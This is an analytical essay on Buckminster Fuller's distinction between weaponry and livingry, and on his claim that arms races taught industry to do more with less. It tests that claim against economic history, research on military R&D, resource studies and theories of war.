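# Buckminster Fuller on weaponry, livingry and technology born of war

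## What Fuller meant by weaponry, killingry and livingry

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer, inventor and lecturer, best known for the geodesic dome, a light shell of interlocking triangles that stands without columns. For much of his career he argued that the industrial skill that went into weapons could instead give everyone on Earth a high standard of living. He called the tools of war "weaponry" and their purpose "killingry", and he called the tools that support life "livingry".

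Fuller's interest in military technology began in the US Navy. After Harvard expelled him, he offered the Navy his family's boat on condition that he command it, and by July 1916 he was wearing an ensign's uniform and fitting out the boat to patrol the coast of Maine. In *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*, the historian Peder Anker (2007) describes Fuller's ten weeks of officer training at Annapolis in 1918 and his posting in convoy communications, which lasted until his discharge in August 1919. Fuller later said that the boat had taught him the art of doing "more with less", and he continued to picture society as a crew in need of good officers.

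In 1927 Fuller lost his job, cut off his friends and, according to Anker, went silent for a year. In a late essay, copyright 1983, on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Dymaxion House Ford Museum* page, he recalled becoming convinced that year that politics could never solve humanity's basic problems of survival, and deciding to work on them through inventions, "technologically reforming the environment instead of trying politically to reform the people". But the historian Patrick McCray (2016), in *Buckminster Fuller's Geometric Futures*, calls him "anything but a reliable narrator". The New York Review of Architecture's *Dome Improvement*, which draws on Alec Nevala-Lee's 2022 biography, reports that Fuller claimed to have foiled a German plot to land saboteurs in New England, a story he had taken from a silent film.

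Fuller made his argument about war mainly in *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938), *Utopia or Oblivion* (1969), *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969) and *Critical Path* (1981). He developed its vocabulary gradually across these books.

### The four terms

Ephemeralization is the oldest of these terms and comes from *Nine Chains to the Moon*. It means getting more and more performance from less and less material, energy and time. Fuller measured it as performance per pound, per erg of energy and per second. He expected the trend to continue until, in principle, everything could be done with almost nothing. His favourite example was the communications satellite. By the figures in *Critical Path*, a quarter-ton satellite outperformed 175,000 tons of transatlantic copper cable, a 700,000-fold saving in weight.

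The definition applies equally to peaceful and military uses. Fuller thought that arms races had driven the trend more than anything else, and he used the same sort of ratio to describe what the superpowers got for their military budgets, which was the ability to "kill ever-more people, at ever-greater distances, in ever-shorter time". He therefore needed other words to distinguish good uses of the trend from bad ones.

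Fuller paired the words killingry and livingry in two texts of 1963, "Prime Design" and "World Design Initiative". Gene Keyes quotes both in an essay that he wrote in 1970 as a student at Southern Illinois University, where Fuller was a professor, and later put online as *Bucky and Pick* (2009). In "Prime Design", Fuller writes that the military serviceman, considered as a designer, has had real authority over design, but only to improve his own tools. He calls these tools weaponry and gives "their physical objective" as "killingry, the negative of livingry". In these texts, then, weaponry is the equipment and killingry is its purpose. In "World Design Initiative", he tells designers that once they have shown the world a working model of the alternative, it will "vote for your LIVINGRY, forsaking the obsolete KILLINGRY". Keyes preferred the blunter "killingry", and noticed that Fuller more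 often wrote "weaponry" in *Utopia or Oblivion*.

By the 1980s Fuller also used "weaponry" for the firms and engineering talent that serve the military. He writes of a weaponry industry and of big business with a weaponry "fixation". This wider sense matters because an aircraft factory can change its product, even though a missile can't be turned into a house.

Fuller defines livingry most fully in *Critical Path*, where he gives its essence as "human-life advantaging and environment controlling", meaning that it helps people live and keeps their surroundings fit to live in. The essay on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's page instead lists artifacts. These include the Dymaxion House, a factory-made dwelling that he said weighed three tons, or 3 percent of the weight of an ordinary family house, as well as a 250-pound one-piece bathroom, windmills and a floating breakwater. The list also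 includes a world map, a system of geometry and the Chronofile, Fuller's archive of his own correspondence. An archive of letters does not clearly fit the definition in *Critical Path*, and by then the word had become partly a name for Fuller's collected works.

### The belief that there is not enough

Fuller thought that weaponry rested on the mistaken idea that the Earth cannot support everyone, so that in the end "it has to be either you or me". He traced this idea to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. If population runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over successive periods while food runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, food per head stays level for one period, then falls to three quarters, a half and five sixteenths of its starting level. With different starting numbers, the shortage would still come, but at a different time.

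In *Critical Path* Fuller uses this to explain the politics of the Cold War. In his account, Malthus in 1800 became the first person to receive a full inventory of the world's vital and economic statistics, and found in it that most people would always live in want. Darwin then added that only the fittest survive. Marx concluded that the workers were the fittest, since they knew how to handle the tools and the seeds. The rich replied that their wealth proved their own fitness. Each camp therefore believed it had the fairest or cleverest way of coping with an incurable shortage. Since they disagreed completely, only all-out war could settle which system should survive, and until then both had to arm. Fuller put the combined military spending of the United States and the Soviet Union at over $200 billion a year for thirty years and $400 billion in the latest year, $6.4 trillion in all.

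On this view, the two enemy governments both assumed there was not enough to go around. As long as that was true, selfishness was prudent for both, and appeals to conscience would achieve little. Fuller therefore wanted to tackle the shortage first and let political change follow.

Fuller's history is shaky. Malthus published his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, two years before the supposed inventory, and his chief evidence for the speed of population growth came from North America. A bigger problem is that Marx despised Malthus's theory and blamed poverty on capitalism, which is nearly the opposite of believing that nature imposes a shortage. Fuller needs both camps to believe in scarcity, but Marx is the wrong source for the communists' belief. He could make a weaker claim, that both governments behaved during the Cold War as though one side's security had to come at the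 other's expense. That claim does not depend on where either side got its ideas.

Fuller's position on scarcity also shifted. Anker dates his quarrel with the Malthusians to the silent year after 1927, when Fuller decided that they gave too much weight to economics and too little to engineering. At that stage, he was forecasting that technology would be able to provide for everyone. In *Critical Path*, he claims that it reached that point only about 1970 and that "it could never have been done before". By his reckoning, the leaders who armed in 1950 were therefore right about the means then available, but the leaders of 1980 were out of date.

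### The geodesic dome, a hard case

Fuller's list of livingry includes the geodesic dome, a simple example of ephemeralization. Doubling a sphere's diameter multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so each cubic foot of shelter has half as much surface to build and to lose heat through. The triangles make the shell strong for its weight, and a helicopter can carry a dome.

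Those are also military virtues. As McCray points out, the dome came from Black Mountain College in North Carolina, not a military laboratory. Fuller and his students tried to build one there from Venetian blind slats in 1948, but it collapsed. The following summer they built one from aluminium tubes that stood. But that same year, 1949, Fuller also oversaw a demonstration dome at the Pentagon and worked with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on another to shelter Air Force planes and their crews.

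One of the best-known military uses of Fuller's domes was on the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic from western Alaska to Baffin Island, built to warn of a Soviet attack. Steingard (2018) records in *The Distant Early Warning Line* that construction began in spring 1955 and took two years, and that the domes protected the radar from the Arctic conditions. By 1958, advances in missile technology had made the stations' warning inadequate.

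The Marine Corps was the other customer, but accounts of its orders disagree. McCray says that the Marines had 300 domes built for quick deployment to combat zones. The New York Review of Architecture says the Corps ordered several hundred in 1955 and stored almost all of them in underground bunkers, as shelters for use after a nuclear war. Fuller told *Time* magazine, in *Fuller Future*, that the Corps had "almost 1,000 domes in use". The historian Alex Soojung-Kim Pang, in Invention & Technology's *Whose Dome Is It Anyway?*, writes that a project for combat-zone aircraft hangars excited Fuller, "though little came of it". Some of these accounts may describe different orders. Fuller's figure is the least trustworthy, given his record as a witness, though *Time*'s *The Dymaxion American*, a 1964 cover story, does report Marines living and working in domes from Antarctica to Okinawa.

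There is no sign that working for the Marines embarrassed Fuller. He set his architecture students prototype assignments for the Marine programme, and according to Pang he told a major in the Corps that they had made a "double-barreled Geodesic weapon that could win both hot and cold wars". For the cold war, he imagined aircraft parachuting mass-produced domes into poor but friendly countries to serve as factories, schools and hospitals. He was calling schools and hospitals part of a weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the vocabulary he would use in 1963.

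Fuller later described the dome differently. In a recording from MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, he presents it as "more with less" applied directly to the home front, without waiting for obsolete weapons technology to reach civilians. This fits the dome's origin at an art college but omits its military buyers in the 1950s. Civilians did eventually become the main users. Fuller counted more than 300,000 domes by 1983, a third of them in children's playgrounds, and even his high figure for the Marines is only about a third of one percent of that total.

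Around 1970, Keyes asked Fuller why the Marines and the DEW Line had domes when Calcutta had none. In a 1961 interview, Fuller had described people dying in the streets of Calcutta and had said that one papermaking machine could soon print 3,000 house-sized domes a day from waterproof paperboard. Fuller took the question as an attack because Maoist demonstrators had been heckling him about the Marine domes. He replied that Mao himself wanted him to come to China and teach dome-building, and he almost shouted that love was the most important thing. He then apologised and explained that it was good that the domes had proved themselves in the Arctic and under Marine helicopters, because otherwise people might have thought them fit only for hot dog stands.

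Military service can explain why the Marines got domes first, but not why Calcutta was still waiting for them some fifteen years after the DEW Line went up, when nobody doubted that a dome would stand. Keyes, who admired Fuller, thought that politics could not "be so easily brushed aside", and pointed out that the US State Department kept Fuller out of China.

The dome is also hard to classify under the definitions. If livingry is a kind of object, as the list of artifacts suggests, then a dome is livingry even when it covers a radar set on the DEW Line. Pang's history is evidence against that reading. In the 1950s the dome was an emblem of American military power and capitalism, but by 1970 communes were building domes of the same shape from salvaged plywood and old car tops to reject both. Pang concludes that people supply the politics they believe they find in a technology.

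Sorting technology by its immediate use works little better. A dome that keeps a Marine warm and dry almost exactly fits the definition of livingry as environment control for human benefit. The Army Signal Corps commissioned 200 of Fuller's earlier round metal shelters in 1942, and Project Diana's *Camp Evans and the Legacy of Buckminster Fuller* quotes a headline promoting the same unit as "A Shelter in War - A Beach House in Peacetime". Even bombs could count as livingry by this test, because in the late 1920s, as Anker reports, Fuller proposed using them to blast the foundation pits for his mass-produced apartment towers and save construction time.

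That leaves purpose, which fits the 1963 wording, where killingry is the "objective" of the tools, but we still have to decide whose purpose counts. Fuller meant his domes for everyone, but the Marine Corps decided where they went because it was paying. If the payer's purpose settles the matter, the same dome is weaponry in a Marine bunker and livingry over a family in Calcutta. Some cases still fit neither category, such as the dome that housed the American exhibit at the 1956 trade fair in Kabul, which was meant to impress Afghans more than the Soviet pavilion did. But the distinction works reasonably well for budgets and factories, and Fuller applied it to them when he called for the best aeronautical and engineering plants to go over "from weaponry to livingry production".

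## How Fuller thought arms races taught industry to do more with less

Fuller wanted the aircraft plants in particular because he thought they had learned something that house builders had not. He never set out in order how they had learned it, but his argument in *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* and *Critical Path* comes down to four premises:

1. Governments release very large sums for new technology only when they fear destruction.
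2. Much of that money goes into ships, aircraft and rockets, which reward performance per pound, so industry learns to do more with less.
3. Most of the tools that make weapons are general-purpose tools, and they outlast the war.
4. The gains reach civilian life as unplanned side effects, after delays that differ from one industry to another.

### Fear and money

In *Critical Path*, Fuller says that leaders find "gargantuanly large, adequate funds" for new technology only when they believe their own power is in danger of destruction. He credits preparations for a third world war with producing computers, transistors, rockets and satellites. He had expressed a similar idea in a 1932 article, quoted by Anker, recalling that in the wartime Navy, with ethical bars "down", creative powers had thrived and science had become more "practical".

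Fuller's prime example was the Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969. In his account, the Second World War had taught both superpowers that whoever flew highest could best direct gunfire, and the Moon was a permanent high platform. President Kennedy released the money because the Soviet Union was ahead in space. But Fuller also estimated that reaching the Moon took about two million separate tasks, and that earlier generations had completed a million of them before Kennedy spent anything. By that estimate, fear of the Soviet Union funded only about half the work, though Fuller admitted in a footnote that the two million was only an order of magnitude.

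Budget figures support him on the scale of wartime spending. The American military took 1.7 percent of national output in 1940, about 39 percent at the wartime peak and 3.7 percent in 1948. But the word "only" makes the premise too strong. Private investors paid for most of Britain's railways in peacetime, and *Critical Path* itself describes the huge dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government built in response to the crash of 1929. Fuller was more careful in his late essay on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Livingry* page, where he says that research money comes in emergencies, "usually in the area of weaponry", which allows for a depression or an epidemic having the same effect.

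### Performance per pound

In the chapter of *Critical Path* about his own working life, Fuller gives his fullest account of how making weapons taught industry to do more with less. Builders on land, he says, took their methods from castles and fortresses, where safety meant higher, thicker and heavier walls. But a ship can float only as much weight as the water it pushes aside, so each ton of hull leaves a ton less for guns, fuel or cargo. Fuller dates the breakthrough to 1917, when the metals, chemicals and electronics in new ships and planes began to give more performance for less weight, energy and time. After the war, arms contractors got back factories that the government had equipped with new tools. They looked for civilian products to make there, and this carried the gains into the domestic economy.

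Rockets are the extreme case. The speed a rocket gains equals the speed of its exhaust times the natural logarithm of its fuelled weight divided by its empty weight. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to drag and gravity, and the exhaust of a kerosene engine leaves at about 3. A single-stage rocket must therefore weigh about 23 times as much on the ground as in orbit, and every pound saved in its structure saves some 22 pounds of propellant. Real rockets reduce this ratio by dropping empty stages on the way up, but extra weight still requires a lot more propellant.

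The naval evidence is weaker, because a treaty to restrain an arms race, rather than the race itself, forced battleship designers to get more out of each ton. For decades navies got better battleships mainly by building bigger ones. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society for the American sea services, this worked because the space inside a ship, as with a dome, grows faster than its outer skin, so a bigger ship has more room for guns and engines for each ton of armour. Designers lost this "simple remedy" when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships. By 1925, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1925), material quality was "the only unlimited variable".

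Firepower per ton did not always rise either. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1939) compares two American cruisers named *Detroit*. The old one carried ten 5-inch guns on 2,089 tons, and the new one ten 6-inch guns on 7,050. If the weight of a shell grows with the cube of its width, the newer ship fired about half as much metal per ton of ship. It was also faster and carried aircraft, so the result depends partly on what one counts as performance.

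Performance per pound of weight is also different from performance per dollar. The American Interest's *Breaking the Bank* (2007) links the rising unit cost of weapons to small orders, which lose the savings of mass production. Each upgrade of the F-16 fighter also made production less efficient for a while, and by 2006 the planes were "scarcely the same aircraft" as those of 1978. A fighter can therefore do more per pound and still become more expensive. This makes it a poor model for housing, because families need a low price more than they need light walls.

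### The Great Pirates

Fuller gave this lesson a much longer history, which he called the story of the Great Pirates. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Buckminster Fuller*, a short biography, he began to develop the story around his time in the Navy. In *Operating Manual*, he says a few sea captains were the first people to understand the world as a whole, and secretly ruled it through "stooge" kings. They hired designers like Leonardo da Vinci to plan their ships, dockyards and mines. They also invented schools, so that clever young men would become specialists and never challenge them. He says they lost their power in the First World War, when fighting moved into chemistry and electronics and they could no longer judge by eye whether their experts were right, and that the crash of 1929 wiped them out.

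*Critical Path* gives a more sober version, running from the siege of Troy through Venice to the East India Company of 1600 and the British victory at Trafalgar in 1805. Historians can support much of this. European states used navies to protect chartered trading companies, and Britain dominated the oceans after Trafalgar. Naval demand also produced some of the earliest mass production. In the 1800s, the Royal Navy's dockyard at Portsmouth installed machines that let ten unskilled men make as many pulley blocks as 110 craftsmen.

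There is no comparable evidence for a hidden class of rulers above the kings. British naval spending left a long public record of taxes, loans and parliamentary votes. Fuller says the pirates left no such evidence because they worked in secret, which makes the claim impossible to test. His economic argument depends only on navies having paid for better tools, whether or not the pirates existed.

### What the world wars left behind

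Fuller noticed that earlier wars, fought over farmland, had ruined winners and losers alike, whereas the industrial countries came out of both world wars able to produce more than before. *Operating Manual* gives four reasons. All but a few of the tools in a war economy can make things other than arms. Bombs and fire destroyed old brick and wooden buildings that owners had kept using because they already had them, but left the machinery almost unharmed. Engineers working around wrecked plants found substitute methods that were often better. The metals survived, so manufacturers could reuse them in new tools that did more per pound.

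In 1850, the economist Frédéric Bastiat answered arguments like this with the example of a boy who breaks a shopkeeper's window. Everyone sees the glazier's new income, but the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought shoes, and now has only the window he started with. Fuller compares a country in 1945 only with the same country as it entered the war. The right comparison is therefore with what it would have built by 1945 without the war, using the same metal and labour and with its dead still alive.

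Two of his reasons also fail to explain his main case, the United States, which he says gained most from the First World War. Nobody bombed its factories in either war, so it had no ruins to clear or wrecked plants to work around. Japan, which he presents as a loser that became a winner, lost a third of its industrial machine tools, according to John Dower's history of the occupation, *Embracing Defeat* (1999).

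The general-purpose tools are Fuller's best reason, since a lathe that has turned gun parts can turn car parts. But ephemeralization requires getting more out of each machine, not just having more machines. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field finds that American manufacturing productivity fell between 1941 and 1945. Manufacturers had to switch from familiar goods to ones they had little experience making, and shortages of materials such as rubber left plants idle.

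Fuller's more convincing example is the GI Bill, which sent American veterans to college after 1945, when there were too few jobs for them. He thought the know-how they gained had led to the greatest prosperity in history. The war made this large civilian programme politically acceptable because politicians could present the money as a reward for service, when they would have called it a handout in peacetime.

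### Precession and the lags

Fuller called the way these gains reach civilians "precession". In physics, the word describes how a spinning gyroscope responds to a push by turning at a right angle to it. Fuller widened it to cover any effect of moving bodies on other moving bodies, and then any side effect of purposeful action. His model was the honeybee, which enters a flower for nectar and accidentally carries off pollen, which lets the plants reproduce. In the same way, he argued, people seeking weapons have "inadvertently" developed the means to support everyone.

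Some of Fuller's physics is wrong. He says that precession makes the Earth circle the Sun, but the Earth is already moving sideways and gravity bends its path. His bee analogy has a more serious problem. Bees pollinate flowers reliably because flowers evolved to attract them with nectar, and no similar process links missile programmes to housing. Some weapons research will have civilian uses, but the analogy gives no way to tell how much. Fuller relies instead on his belief that evolution intends humanity to succeed.

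In *Critical Path*, Fuller puts the lag between invention and industrial use at two years in electronics, five in aerodynamics, ten in automobiles, fifteen in railways, twenty-five in big-city buildings and fifty in single-family houses. These figures, based on his own experience, don't measure how long a military technology takes to reach civilians. They are also rough. Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947, and the first consumer products to use it, hearing aids, came about five years later.

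On the Buckminster Fuller Institute's Livingry page, Fuller extends the lag for houses to between fifty and seventy-five years and relates each product's lag to how fast it moves. Radio waves travel at 186,000 miles per second, airliners at 500 miles per hour, and skyscrapers hardly at all. This comparison is more a curiosity than an explanation. He comes closer to explaining the lag when he complains that the housing industry has never employed scientists to research plumbing, and when he blames licensing, zoning and building laws for holding back new houses.

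Fuller's own Dymaxion House supports his argument only in part. In 1927 he took a model home published by the American Institute of Architects and calculated that it weighed 150 tons, including the pipes and wires out to the city mains. He then used aircraft methods to design a house with the same floor area and volume, and calculated that it would weigh three tons. According to The Henry Ford's *What If We Reimagine How We Construct Houses and Humanity*, the aviation industry's aluminium and high-strength alloys took 16 years to catch up with his ideas. At the end of the Second World War, workers at a Beech Aircraft factory in Wichita stamped out more than 3,000 parts for the house, which weighed 6,000 pounds when finished, the three tons he had forecast. Aviation had supplied the means to build the house, but it never went into mass production.

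### The satellite and the cable

Fuller's 700,000-fold saving for the communications satellite compares the weight of the copper cable with that of the satellite alone, leaving out the ground stations and the rocket. Borchers, in *Please, pay! ARPA message at 55 kilobits/s*, describes an American satellite of almost exactly the weight Fuller used, the 225-kilogram Courier 1B, which was launched on a Thor rocket in 1960 and worked for 17 days. The Thor was a ballistic missile that weighed about 50 tons with its fuel. Fuller's 175,000 tons of cable would still weigh about 3,500 times as much as a rocket like that.

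Measured by calls carried or yearly cost, the satellite's advantage is remarkable for a few years' progress but far smaller than 700,000-fold. NASA credits John Pierce of Bell Labs with perhaps the first careful assessment of communications satellites, in 1954 and 1955. Pierce estimated that one satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once, about 28 times the 36 carried by the first transatlantic telephone cable, which Invention & Technology says cost $42 million. U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Satellite Communications* (1962) gives an estimated cost of $8,500 to $10,000 a year for a satellite voice channel, compared with $240,000 to lease a conventional one, which makes the satellite channel 24 to 28 times cheaper.

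Undersea cables later regained their lead over satellites. In 1988, seven years after *Critical Path*, telephone companies opened the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which carried about 40,000 calls at once as pulses of light in glass. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, now estimates that undersea cables carry about 99 percent of international data. Satellites remain essential for ships, aircraft and remote places.

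Fibre fits Fuller's general trend, since a strand of glass thinner than a pencil lead carries far more than a thick copper cable. But it counts against his satellite example, because fibre systems are heavier than satellites and still beat them on capacity and cost. Its origins also don't fit his view that arms races taught industry to do more with less. Charles Kao and George Hockham proposed it in 1966 at a British telephone-equipment company, and the glassmaker Corning produced the first practical fibre in 1970.

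### Did technology need military money?

Fuller tends to conflate the claim that military money came first with the claim that the technology could not have come without it. Whether military funding was the best way to get the technology is a separate question.

Military money did come first for rockets, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer. But two other items on Fuller's list have mixed origins. AT&T paid for the research that produced the transistor, and Pierce was working for the same company when he assessed satellites, though they were later launched on rockets derived from missiles. The armed forces mattered to electronics more as customers. In the early 1960s, missiles and the Apollo computer took most of the integrated circuits that American firms made. Even aircraft are a doubtful case. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,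 most of the advances behind the carrier planes of the Second World War began in civilian aviation, when governments were spending little on it.

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan traced the history of six technologies: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet and spaceflight. He concluded that all six would have developed more slowly without military research and purchasing, and that some would have come much later or not at all. His conclusion is the strongest support for Fuller, but it rests on judgments about what would have happened otherwise. Ruttan also chose technologies in which the military had played a large part, so his cases can't show how often civilian funding achieves the same result.

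In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent about half a billion dollars on American war research, including radar and penicillin. They compared places that received more of this money for a given technology with places that received less. The better-funded places went on to produce more patents in that technology, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s. These places also gained new firms and jobs. A short burst of war funding can therefore have effects that last for decades, though part of the effect may be research that would otherwise have been done in another county.

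Military research might also replace work that companies would have paid for themselves. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), using data on industries across rich countries and on French firms. Because governments may fund industries that are already promising, they looked at changes in defence research that came from national military priorities, which have little to do with any one industry's prospects. A 10 percent rise in government-funded research in an industry led to a 5 to 6 percent rise in private research there, and productivity rose too.

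These findings support Fuller's view that military research can strengthen civilian industry. They don't show that it is the best way, because none of the three studies compares military research with an equal sum spent just as urgently on housing or medicine. Fuller didn't think it was the best way. In *The Comprehensive Man*, Fuller (1959) complained of the "second-hand inept conversion of war-production-born technology to peaceful needs", which came only after enormous waste on obsolete weapons, and he wanted designers to work directly on what people needed.

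## Whether livingry could replace weaponry and end war

Fuller expected designers to end war as well as bad housing if they worked directly on what people needed. He believed nations fight because there has never been enough to go round, whatever the immediate dispute. He thought better design could make the resources already in use support everyone, so designers could remove the cause of war by building working models of a better life for factories to mass-produce instead of weapons.

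### Fuller's arithmetic

In a passage Keyes quotes from *Utopia or Oblivion*, Fuller says that the world's resources could support only 44 percent of humanity at the design standards of the 1960s. He says designers had to triple what people got from each pound of material, each kilowatt and each hour of work. Keyes could not tell where Fuller's estimate came from. Tripling performance would also have left little room for population growth. About 3.3 billion people were alive in 1965, so 44 percent was about 1.5 billion. Tripled performance from the same resources would have supported about 4.4 billion, and the world's population passed that around 1980.

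Fuller estimated that the world's machinery turned only 4 percent of the energy it consumed into useful work, and he thought that raising this to 12 percent, or even 10, would give everyone a decent life. Both targets were lower than the efficiencies he gave for car engines (15 percent), jet engines (65 percent) and fuel cells (up to 80 percent). He measured living standards in "energy slaves", a unit he had used in *Fortune* magazine in 1940. One energy slave does as much work in a year as a person working eight hours a day, or 37.5 million foot-pounds. Fuller assumed that in an economy without weapons a family of five could live well on 100 energy slaves. By his figures, an American family of that size already had 765 in 1940, though much of that energy went into weapons.

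Fuller thought the world would reach abundance by accident in about thirty years, as people got tools and techniques second-hand from the arms race, but that direct effort could achieve it in ten. The difference mattered to him because he doubted that humanity would last thirty years. In 1965 he wrote that if the arms race continued, the chance of human survival would drop below 50-50 within ten to twenty years. Even odds over that period correspond to a risk of between 3.4 and 6.7 percent a year, if the risk is constant. At that rate, humanity would have a 50 to 71 percent chance of surviving a ten-year programme but only a 13 to 35 percent chance of surviving thirty years.

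### Is there enough for everyone?

Recent research supports Fuller's claim that the Earth can provide for everyone, if the standard of living is decent rather than lavish. *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024) defines that standard by a list of goods and services instead of an income. A household of four gets 60 square metres of housing, a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. Each person gets 50 litres of water a day and at least 4,900 kilometres of travel a year, and everyone has schools and hospitals. Supplying all this to 8.5 billion people in 2050 would take 14.7 gigajoules of energy per person a year with the most efficient technology now available, or 21.5 with technology already in wide use. In total, it would take 30 to 44 percent of the energy and 29 to 42 percent of the materials the world used in 2019.

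Fuller's guess was the right order of magnitude. A hundred energy slaves for a family of five is about one gigajoule of useful work per person, which at 4 percent efficiency takes about 25 gigajoules of energy. The comparison is inexact because Fuller counted all the energy an economy consumed, while the modern estimates leave out losses in power stations and refineries.

Fuller's date of about 1970 for when abundance became possible also looks reasonable. According to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, people used an average of 23 kilograms of materials a day in 1970, or 8.4 tonnes a year. The less ambitious of Hickel and Sullivan's two scenarios needs only 4.74 tonnes per person a year. However, that scenario relies on renewable energy and efficient modern cookers, so the same comforts would have taken more material in 1970.

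In the long run, energy supply need not be the limit. In *Critical Path*, Fuller puts human energy use at one four-millionth of one percent of the Earth's energy income, nearly all of it from the Sun. His figure is too low by a factor of more than 20,000. People used roughly 10 terawatts in 1980 and sunlight delivers about 174,000, so the true share was about one part in 17,000, which still leaves an enormous surplus.

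But Fuller promised more than a decent standard of living. He wanted everyone to live better than "any human minority or single individual has ever known". Hickel and Sullivan calculate that giving 8.5 billion people even the average consumption of rich countries would take 3.1 times the energy and 2.5 times the materials the world uses now. To reach that level without using more energy, designers would still have to achieve the tripling of efficiency that Fuller asked for sixty years ago.

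Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed*, found that the world already uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials needed for everyone to live decently, yet about half of countries use too little. At its present level of inequality, India would need an average of about 38 gigajoules of energy per person to bring its poorest tenth up to that standard, but it uses 17. Consumption is growing four times faster in the countries that already have enough. Fuller treated want as a problem of production, but fourteen of the 59 countries short of energy could close the gap without using more energy, by cutting inequality to about Norway's level.

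### Efficiency and the rebound effect

More efficient technology doesn't always reduce the total resources people use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased England's coal consumption, as MIT's *Technological progress alone won't stem resource use* recounts. The engines made coal power cheaper, so people bought more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect.

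Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, put the effect into a formula. Total use of a material changes each year by roughly

n − k + e(k + g)

where n is population growth, k is the yearly improvement in the technology, g is growth in income per person, and e is how strongly demand responds to lower prices and higher incomes. Suppose that population grows by 1 percent and income by 3 percent, while the technology improves by 10 percent. If e is 0.5, material use changes by 1 − 10 + 6.5, a fall of 2.5 percent a year. If e is 1, it rises by 4 percent, and faster improvement makes no difference because the two k terms cancel.

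Magee and Devezas applied the formula to 57 products and technologies, mostly chemicals, and found no case in which total material use was falling. Computer memory chips improved by 44 percent a year, but demand for memory grew by 60 percent. The method is crude, since it infers savings in material from falling prices, and the data on chemicals stop in 1972, so they also looked directly at the consumption of 69 materials between 1960 and 2010. Only six declined. Legal restrictions on toxic substances reduced the use of asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium, and wool lost its market to synthetic fibres.

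Andrew McAfee of MIT calls dematerialization, the fall in the amount of material an economy needs, "the best environmental news in the world", according to Eastwood in *Why economic growth hasn't ruined the planet*. But McAfee's evidence comes largely from the United States, and the International Resource Panel reports that world material use rose from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. Tripling efficiency should cut the energy needed for the same services by two thirds, so losing half of that saving to rebound would leave a cut of one third.

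The rebound effect is a small problem for Fuller's hopes of raising living standards and a larger one for his argument about peace. A poor family that gets a more efficient stove and cooks more with it is better off, which is what he wanted. But if total demand for oil or copper keeps rising, governments can still quarrel over supplies, however little each product uses.

### Does scarcity cause war?

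Fuller's theory fits some wars well. Hitler wanted land in eastern Europe partly because he believed Germany could not feed itself without it, and Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 after the Americans cut off its oil. Both countries lost territory in 1945 and later became far richer than they had ever been. This suggests, as Fuller would have said, that their leaders were wrong to think they needed an empire to prosper.

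But scarcity alone does not explain why governments fight over a resource instead of dividing it, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries dispute an oilfield worth 100, the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger country can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30. Any division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon argued that such bargains fail mainly because governments bluff about their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal, problems that doubling the oil would not solve.

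Governments also fight for things that designers can't make more of. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved major powers. He classified 58 percent of the motives as standing, 18 percent as security and only 7 percent as material interest. Classifying motives takes a lot of judgment, and a ruler who wants glory may want land as well. But even if Lebow's figures are far off, standing is a difficult case for Fuller because only one country can be first.

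The link between poverty and civil war is stronger. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied 41 African countries. War damages economies, so they used changes in rainfall to pick out economic slumps that war had not caused. A five-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by about half. The economist Antonio Ciccone later disputed how they measured rainfall shocks. If the result holds, livingry might prevent some civil wars. But Fuller was thinking mainly of the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither needed the other's land or oil.

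### Houses from an aircraft factory

Fuller had tried to turn a weapons plant over to livingry in the 1940s, with the Dymaxion House, designed to weigh 3 tons instead of 150. As the Second World War ended, aircraft factories needed new work and the United States was short of houses. Beech Aircraft in Wichita had the sheet-metal tools and the skilled workers. Designing Buildings' *Bucky's Ordering* quotes Fuller's list of the project's sponsors, which included organised labour, the War Production Board and the War Manpower Commission. Even this livingry project began with military money. According to Fuller (1982), the Air Force ordered the prototype and paid $54,000 for it, including a full set of spare parts. After the war the government passed it to a private company that had raised $200,000 from about 300 investors.

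Time's *Fuller's Fancy* reported that Beech was tooling up and expected to be making 200 houses a day by the following January. A Beech promotion quoted by King Air magazine promised 60,000 a year at $6,500 each, the price of a Cadillac. The Henry Ford says there were more than 30,000 unsolicited orders, while Fuller says there were 37,000. Yet Beech made only two houses and left one of them unassembled, according to Popular Science's *After WWII, flying saucer-shaped houses almost filled American suburbs*.

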